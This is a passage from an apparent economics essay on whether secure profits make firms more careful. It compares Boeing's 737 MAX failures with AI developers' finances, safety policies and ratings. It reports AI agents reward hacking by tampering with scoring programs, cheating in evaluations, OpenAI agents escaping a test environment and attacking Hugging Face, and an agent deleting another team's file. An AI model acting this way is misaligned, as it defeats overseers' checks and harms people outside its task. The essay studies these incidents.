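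Rivalry with Airbus is a better explanation for the hurry. Boeing changed its plans within months of the call from American Airlines, and made its promise to Southwest to win orders. Its executives seem to have thought waiting was riskier than gambling, as in the earlier example of the pre-emption effect. The industry was about as concentrated as it could be without being a monopoly, yet the two companies competed fiercely for each large order.

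Competition with Airbus does not explain all of Boeing's decisions, however. The aircraft already had a second sensor, which Boeing connected to MCAS after the crashes. Using both sensors from the start might have drawn more attention to MCAS, but it would not have required a new aircraft. Competition also did not require Boeing to keep quiet about the broken alert.

The third explanation is that Boeing's decision-makers did not treat the franchise as their own. Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that it was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the committee that costs and schedules gradually came to matter more than engineering. After the MAX's first flight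 in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

Paying managers in shares should in theory make them protect the franchise, since a share price reflects future profits, but investors in Boeing could not see the danger. Its shares rose 15 percent, from $383 three weeks before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second, so a manager watching the price would have had little warning even after 189 people had died on the Lion Air flight. By December 2019 the shares had fallen to $355. Share buybacks also tend to raise the price, whereas a sensor that prevents an accident has no visible effect on it.

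This third explanation seems to account best for why the warnings had so little effect, and rivalry for why Boeing was in a hurry. The two are compatible, because managers paid to meet a schedule will feel a rival's pressure more strongly than a distant risk.

The $19 billion loss shows that the franchise was at stake. That risk did not restrain Boeing because few people both understood the danger and stood to lose much from it. The test pilot and some engineers knew about the problem but owned little of the company, and the shareholders knew nothing about MCAS. Teal had the authority to stop the redesign but did not know how the system worked. Franchise-value models usually treat the firm as one person who knows the odds, which poorly describes a company with more than 150,000 employees.

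One case cannot show how much any of these causes mattered. Researchers study Boeing because its aircraft crashed, while a profitable company that fixed a similar flaw in time would attract no inquiry. Airbus worked in the same duopoly, also with a full order book, and had no comparable disaster with the A320neo, so neither rents nor rivalry made such crashes inevitable. But Airbus had launched first and was under less pressure to catch up. The merger with McDonnell Douglas both removed a competitor and brought in new managers, so later changes at Boeing could be due to either. Nobody knows whether Boeing would have built a safer aircraft if it had been poorer or had more rivals.

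### The door plug and the courts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had opened the plug during a repair and had not put its four bolts back. It blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

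Boeing already knew by then how expensive a safety failure could be, but that had not been enough to fix the factory Pierson had warned about in 2018. Its finances had also changed, with losses in every year from 2019 to 2023, although it still shared the market with only one large rival. The door plug failure is therefore evidence about a company with market power but no current profit, and lack of money may have played a larger part in it than in the design of the MAX.

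The legal penalties for the two crashes were small compared with the commercial losses. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that it deceived regulators about MCAS, but agreed in 2021 to defer the case. In May 2024 they found that Boeing had not met the agreement's terms (ch-aviation). A new agreement in 2025 required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures, and let it choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). At the earlier profit of $12 million to $15 million per aircraft, $1.1 billion equals Boeing's profit on 73 to 92 MAXs.

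A federal judge dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, according to the Department of Justice. The victims' families had objected. Their lawyer wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that the judge thought the agreement was against the public interest but found no legal basis to block it. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge in March and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

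Boeing still faces civil claims. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). Shareholders have had less success. In July an appeals court ruled that investors could not sue as a group over claims that Boeing had put profit before safety (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). In August a Delaware court dismissed a suit seeking to hold current and former directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the door-plug failure (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). Shareholders' losses deter managers less if managers can expect to escape personal liability.

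### Limits on production

The FAA responded to the door-plug failure by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. It has since relaxed the limit in steps, and in May 2026 it approved 47 a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*). Slow wing production has made that rate hard to sustain (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Boeing nevertheless hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*), and its long-term target is 63. In November 2026, Boeing still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

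A production cap puts a company's future profits at risk even if there is no fatal crash. If Boeing could otherwise have built 47 aircraft a month, a limit of 38 would make it lose nine sales a month. At the old profit per aircraft, it would lose $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year, more than the entire 2025 settlement. Boeing can also regain this profit by satisfying inspectors, which gives managers a reason to fix problems now rather than hope they never cause an accident.

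## Profits and market power among AI developers

Boeing had tens of billions of dollars in future aircraft profits to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known companies that mainly develop AI, have both lost more money than they have made (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Investors still value them at around a trillion dollars or more each. Whether they have a franchise to protect therefore depends mostly on profits they expect to earn later.

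### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results in November. The table combines figures from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, with those in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Some first-quarter figures come from subtracting the later quarters from the totals.

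| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out employees' pay in shares and some charitable donations. Pay in shares is a real cost to the owners, so the adjusted figures make the company look more profitable than it is. However, the third-quarter loss includes a charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

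Anthropic also reported a much larger net loss, $104 billion over the nine months. About $94 billion of it came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When investors become more optimistic about the company, the notes are worth more and the company owes more on paper, so most of the loss reflects investors' expectations rather than the current business. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

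Anthropic was close to breaking even and had plenty of cash, but was not earning large rents. At that level of profit, turning customers away is expensive. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the nine months, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is more than its operating loss of $1.3 billion.

### The margin on serving a model

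A developer's margin on serving customers excludes what it spends on research and on training the next model. Anthropic's reported compute costs combine serving, research and training, so, as Sacra points out, its margin on serving customers can't be calculated from them. The table below shows what that margin would have been in the third quarter if serving customers had accounted for different shares of the compute costs, ignoring all other costs.

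| Share of compute spent on serving customers | Margin on serving them |
|---|---|
| All | 42% |
| Half | 71% |
| A quarter | 85% |

In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo reports a margin far above Anthropic's overall result. The 85 percent figure must leave out much of the compute bill, because compute alone took 58 percent of third-quarter revenue.

The margin on serving customers is close to the Lerner index, and a value of 0.7 would normally suggest considerable market power. But a developer must keep training new models to hold that margin, because customers would otherwise move to a rival's better model. Only what remains after paying for this research can be rent.

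### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is much further from profit. It had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). That means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts the operating loss higher, at $13.5 billion. It also reports that revenue in November was running at $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier, and that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

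Google and Meta also develop leading models, but they have large profits from other businesses. In 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $130 billion, and Meta made about $60 billion, mostly from advertising. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google is therefore the closest match to the firm in the franchise-value models, whose market power protects its established profits.

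Those profits could make Google more careful with AI if a disaster led to lawsuits or new laws that also damaged its search business. But because of the pre-emption effect, Google might take more risk if it believed people would soon ask a rival's chatbot instead of searching. Advertising profits also let Google and Meta spend heavily on AI for years without earning anything from it. Google could use that money to do more testing or to stay in the race longer, depending on how cautious it is.

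### What the valuations assume

Anthropic sold shares in November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, and they rose on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Little of that value comes from present earnings. If Anthropic made its third-quarter adjusted profit of $2.5 billion every quarter forever, and investors discounted future money at 10 percent a year, those profits would be worth about $100 billion, or roughly 7 percent of the valuation.

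| Part of the valuation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, including money from the share sale | $211 billion | 14% |
| Third-quarter adjusted profit, continued for ever | $100 billion | 7% |
| Expected growth in profits | $1,189 billion | 79% |

The second row overstates profit because it excludes the cost of tax and pay in shares. OpenAI has no operating profit to include. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, and Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that it might seek a much higher valuation.

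Investors can expect a company to grow quickly without expecting it to dominate, because a company in an expanding market can grow without driving out its rivals. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it had been a year before. But to be worth $1.5 trillion, it would still have to grow a great deal. If investors will pay 20 times a company's yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn $75 billion a year. At a profit margin of 25 percent, that would take $300 billion in yearly revenue, almost four times the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra estimates for October. If competition held the margin at the third quarter's adjusted 15 percent, it would take $500 billion, more than six times the October rate.

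Anthropic's plans also make its expected profits look partly like a reward for taking risks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share prospectus, describes the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI. The company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Many safety researchers consider this kind of self-improvement especially dangerous. If Anthropic expects to lose its future profits unless it goes ahead, those profits give it less reason for caution.

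Anthropic's high Tobin's q is a poor guide to how cautious its owners want it to be, because shareholders could lose more than a trillion dollars in a disaster but could also lose much of that if the company fell behind.

Fixed costs add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due within a year. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that customers can leave at any time. The spending commitments work rather like debt, because Anthropic must pay them even if a safety problem delays its next model. It could cover the first few years' payments from its cash, so for now this is a smaller problem than the shortage of money that seemed to make small airlines less safe.

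### One winner or several

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2024 that competition between developers was fierce but might not last. Because most of the cost is in training, a company with more customers has lower average costs. The same general model can write software, answer legal questions and translate, which spreads the cost of training over many markets. Korinek and Vipra worried that the market could tip, meaning that a leader's advantages would grow until rivals could no longer catch up. They also warned that developers might use their position to take over neighbouring markets, and that AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead.

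Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, serving a customer costs $1 a year, and 10 billion customers would each buy a year's service. One company could supply them all at an average cost of $2 per customer. Two companies that each trained a model and served half the market would have an average cost of $3. Economists call such a market a *natural monopoly*, because one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more.

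A 2026 essay in the *Minnesota Law Review* rejects this description of the AI industry because of fast followers, companies that match a leading model soon after its release. In the example, a follower can learn from what the leader did and build an equally good model six months later for $1 billion. If it wins half the market, its average cost is $1.20. To recover the cost of training in the six months before the follower arrives, the leader would have to charge at a rate of $3 a year. After that, the follower could undercut it.

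So far the evidence fits fast followers better than tipping. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new releases change which is best. One of them, the legal-software company Spellbook, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a product that competed with its own. Anthropic's move was the kind of expansion into neighbouring markets that Korinek and Vipra feared, but Spellbook could switch to another supplier. In October Google released a model that outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*).

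Developers also compete with companies that give their models away. Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek publish their models' *weights*, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. The American company Fireworks sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on servers in the United States, so a customer who finds Claude too expensive can switch to an open model without sending data to China. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its own model on an earlier version of Kimi.

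Prices have fallen as a result. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. It still charges five times as much for its Fable 5.1 model as for Sonnet 5.5. This suggests that customers will pay a premium for the best models, although those models may also cost more to run.

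Low prices do not settle the dispute, however. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note by the investment-research firm PitchBook, argues that the lowest prices are below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are covering the difference. Companies might accept such losses because they expect to dominate the market later, which would make today's price war part of a race towards monopoly. They might also have overestimated how profitable the market will become. Either way, the industry has only a handful of leading developers but currently offers them little of the secure profit that the franchise-value hypothesis requires. Competition may even be causing the concentration, since few companies can afford to keep up with the spending on research.

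### The case for fewer developers

Some people favour fewer developers for reasons that do not depend on profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2017 that sharing AI research openly would make the race closer, leaving the leader less time to pause for safety. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The race models in an earlier section mostly support this reasoning, since in them fewer competitors usually take less risk.

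Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023 and proposed an international consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on anyone else developing it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would eventually bring the leading developers into one national project, partly to protect their work from foreign spies.

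Fewer projects should also be easier to monitor. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues pointed out that training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments can find out who has them. Inspectors could watch three data-centre operators more thoroughly than thirty.

A merger could also create rents. Suppose two developers each have revenue of $40 billion and spend $10 billion on serving customers and $30 billion on research, so neither makes a profit. If they merged, kept all their customers and paid for only one research programme, they would earn $30 billion a year, and the owners would have something to lose. But the merged company could spend that $30 billion on faster development, and would have a strong reason to do so if another rival remained. It could also lose the new profit to open models. An American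 limit on the number of developers would not apply to Moonshot, a Chinese company, so protecting rents would require limits on foreign and open models too.

### The case for more

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked in 2024 whether Western countries should combine their AGI projects into one. They thought it was unclear whether this would slow the race, because a large national project might alarm China into speeding up. They thought combining the projects would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would give a few people too much power. A single developer with systems far better than anyone else's could become hard for courts, voters or its own government to control.

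Dependence on a few models creates another danger, because a flaw in one could affect everyone who uses it. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that many institutions' reliance on the same model could cause a future financial crisis. The danger remains even if a dominant developer is more careful than its rivals would have been. Suppose ten developers with equal shares of users each have a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious fault, and a single developer serving all those users would have a 1 percent chance. Faults would be rarer with the single developer, but each would affect all users instead of a tenth of them.

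Rivals also act as a check on one another. An engineer who objects to one company's practices can work for another, and outside researchers can compare several companies' models and safety claims. With a single developer, the public would have no other company to compare it with, and the government might come to depend on the company it was supposed to regulate. That dependence would also make a government rescue seem more likely if the company got into trouble.

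The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman recommended in 2024 that governments treat parts of the AI industry more like railways or electricity networks. Their proposals include separating businesses at different levels of the industry, requiring suppliers to serve customers on equal terms, and building public alternatives. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in the same year about more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the largest technology companies with AI developers. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, sells its models and supplies much of its computing power.

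Tougher antitrust enforcement could make the industry less safe if it also prevented rivals from agreeing to slow down. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield found in 2021 that some forms of cooperation on safety could conflict with competition law. An agreement to delay new models, for example, resembles an agreement to restrict supply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not do so alone. A government could let developers coordinate on testing and timing while still forbidding them to fix prices or merge. This would address the race directly while letting competition determine how many developers there are and how much they profit.

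## How caution has varied among AI developers

In late 2022 Google had the kind of franchise that most AI developers lack, and its executives gave this as a reason for holding back a chatbot. Google had demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. According to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) republished, employees asked at a staff meeting within two weeks of the launch whether the company had missed an opportunity. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of its AI division, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more because people have to trust its answers. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. Dean said that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively,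 according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo likewise contrasted Google with start-ups that had little to lose.

Google soon became less cautious. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which the company planned faster reviews and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to the public in March. In April Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a priority.

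### Why Google changed course

Google's search business was about as valuable in January as in December, so franchise value alone cannot explain the change. But by January Google had more reason to fear losing that business if it waited. Under the earlier pre-emption condition, a firm with a franchise worth 40 and a possible prize of 10 is careful if a rival has a 20 percent chance of taking the franchise while the firm waits, and gambles if the chance is 30 percent. ChatGPT's success could have changed Google's behaviour by raising this risk.

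Google's early restraint has other possible explanations. Dean also mentioned the models' flaws, and a chatbot that invents facts is a poor product for any company, but Google did not fix this problem before changing course. Google may also have been protecting its advertising, since a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for paid links. By Arrow's replacement effect, it would then have had a reason to delay even a perfectly safe chatbot. A rival's success weakens both this motive and Google's fear for its reputation, so the reversal does not show which mattered more. Finally, the executives were speaking to employees who feared that Google had fallen behind, and caution is a more flattering explanation than slowness.

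Google also tried to limit the harm a bad chatbot could do to its business. It released Bard separately from its search engine, and *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the head of Bard told employees in March that the chatbot was "not search". If users see a chatbot as a separate experiment, its mistakes should do less damage to their trust in search. In the general condition for safety, this reduces the share of V that an accident would destroy, so a firm can take more risk without putting its main franchise in as much danger.

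Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8 percent on February 8, 2023, after reports that its chatbot Bard had given a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement. That is about five times the average fall in an airline's shares after a fatal crash. But Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, so investors may have worried more about Google falling behind than about the mistake.

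### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to use. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards against a dangerous ability if another developer releases a system with that ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

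In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks took rivals' models into account in those frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The last four are, or belong to, some of the world's most profitable companies, so secure profits from other businesses did not stop these developers from making their safeguards depend on their rivals'.

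The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards do little good if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model. Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it:

- A developer rarely knows enough about a rival's model and safeguards to compare them with its own, and may be biased in its own favour.
- Some harms grow with the number of people exposed. If more chatbots give dangerous medical advice, more users will receive it.
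- Risks from separate models can add up. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.
- Small changes accumulate. If six developers each relax a safeguard in a way that raises the total risk by 5 percent, the risk ends up 34 percent higher (the figures here are invented).

They also point out that a regulator would hardly let an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people. Under these clauses, one careless developer can lead careful ones to relax their safeguards, much as banks that gamble in Repullo's model make prudence unprofitable for the others.

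Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment from the third version of its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The first version, published in September 2023, had implied that the company would stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

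In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons less related to competition. It said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also said that, without government help, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards, which are meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

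Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it at least matches their overall level of protection |
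| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when race models generally predict the most danger. Its promises depend on its lead and its rivals' behaviour, not on its profits.

Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that developers' safety commitments were worthless. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a footnote in the previous version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. The two GovAI researchers worry that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model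 with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model had not reached a danger threshold, since reaching one would have required expensive safeguards or a pause. Boeing's employees had a similar reason not to call MCAS a new system.

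The history of the promise does not fit a simple version of the franchise-value hypothesis. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $4 billion in mid-2023, a few months before it made the promise, and at $380 billion in the month it dropped it. It had far more to lose by then, but most of this value came from expected future profits, which a pause would also have put at risk. There is no sign that customers punished the company, and its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. A promise about catastrophic risk therefore seems to have been a poor bond of the kind Klein and Leffler described, which depends on customers leaving a company that breaks its word.

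The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Two of these four companies have enormous profits and one has large losses, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main explanation.

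### Calls for everyone to slow down

A developer that refuses to slow down alone may still support a limit that also binds its rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on their risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that commercial incentives could worsen the risks by causing a race to the bottom.

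Anthropic dropped its promise to pause during a quarter in which it lost money, and Amodei called for a slowdown after a quarter with an operating profit. This timing seems to support the franchise-value hypothesis, but a slowdown would also help a leading company keep its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. An incumbent might support limits because a disaster would destroy its franchise or because the limits would hold back its competitors, and its public statements look much the same either way.

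OpenAI's behaviour suggests that a developer does not need profits to favour a slowdown. Both Altman, its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in parts of its frontier-model development.

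A pause is better evidence of caution than an essay because it delays the company's work. Here, a company with large losses paused without waiting for its rivals. But it paused only after a breach, and the hypothesis is mainly about what firms do to prevent such incidents. The breach also affected how people at other companies saw the danger, which could explain why firms with very different finances began to call for restraint at about the same time.

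Most of the public support for a slowdown has strict conditions. The Future of Life Institute found that the developers would stop only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None promised to stop first. According to Axios, the US Treasury has objected that America cannot pause because China will not. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

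### Safety ratings and profits

If money made AI developers more careful, Google DeepMind and Meta should score especially well in independent safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers, with a highest possible score of 4.3. The experts used evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, and 37 indicators covering testing, present harms, safety frameworks, plans for extreme risks, governance and openness.

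| Developer | Main source of money besides AI customers | Score | Grade | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors | 2.66 | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | Investors | 2.28 | C | Down |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's advertising profits | 2.01 | C | None |
| Meta | Advertising profits | 1.32 | D+ | Up |
| Z.ai | Investors | 0.88 | D− | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's other businesses | 0.87 | D− | None |
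| xAI | SpaceX | 0.65 | F | Down |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund | 0.47 | F | Down |
| Mistral | Investors | 0.33 | F | Not graded before |

The two highest and two lowest scores all went to companies without a large profitable business outside AI. The three companies with such a business, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, average 1.40, compared with 1.21 for the other six. xAI is hard to classify because it belongs to SpaceX, which has large rocket and satellite businesses. If xAI is grouped with those three, their average falls to 1.21 and the average for the remaining five rises to 1.32. Because the result depends on how one company is classified, it is very weak evidence of how profits affect caution.

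Changes in the grades offer slightly more support for the hypothesis. They compare each developer with itself, as Rose's fixed effects did for airlines. None of the three developers with large profits from other businesses received a lower grade, while four of the other five did. If the four declines had been spread randomly among the eight companies, this pattern would appear about 7 percent of the time. If xAI is again counted in the richer group, a pattern at least as favourable to that group would appear 24 percent of the time. The changes are also small and cover about half a year, and the grades depend on experts' judgement.

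Other differences between the companies may matter more than money:

- **Mission and staff.** Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements over safety, and the company attracts employees who share this concern. They might have been cautious with or without profits.
- **Governance.** OpenAI has a safety committee that can delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had done so, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring.
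- **Products and customers.** A company that sells AI agents to large businesses may need to satisfy their security departments. One that publishes its models' weights cannot withdraw them after finding a fault.
- **Openness.** The five developers that answered the institute's survey received the five highest scores. They may be more careful than the others, or simply better at documenting what they do.

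Safety could also make a firm more profitable. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff. Anthropic's reputation for safety may therefore have helped it earn more. If so, a link between its finances and its rating would not show that money had made it careful.

The ratings are also low for plans to handle extreme dangers, the area that matters most for catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and all the others an F. Even if richer developers were somewhat more careful, that would not show that any of them was careful enough.

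### How often their models cheat

Tests of AI models measure how the models behave rather than what their developers promise. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, for instance by tampering with the program that scores it. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with those in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

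| Developer | Model | Cheating rate | Another model from the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Claude Opus 5, 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | |

Richer companies do not do better here either. OpenAI has the largest known losses of the first three developers, yet one of its models has the lowest rate. Google has the largest profits, and its rate is higher than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But the rates of two Google models differ far more than those of the best OpenAI and Google models. Alphabet's profits support both Google models, so something else must explain most of the difference between them.

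The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found models cheating in all of its own capability tests. More capable models were not more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that training and alignment techniques caused the behaviour, according to CyberScoop. A well-funded company may still use a method that teaches its models to cheat, especially if it does not notice.

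Small differences in Gray Swan's results may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The ranking also depends on the kind of danger. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

There is also a possible conflict of interest. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and chairs OpenAI's safety committee, which can request delays (Fortune, 2025). Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, but says that it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts. Kolter's two roles do not show that the results favour OpenAI, but they are a reason to want similar tests from other organisations.

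Cheating is also partly an ordinary product fault. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. A business customer would notice this kind of mistake and might choose another supplier, so competition could reduce it, as in Tsoy's model of everyday errors. A low cheating rate is therefore better evidence of a developer's reliable products than of its willingness to give up profit to protect outsiders.

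### Character.AI

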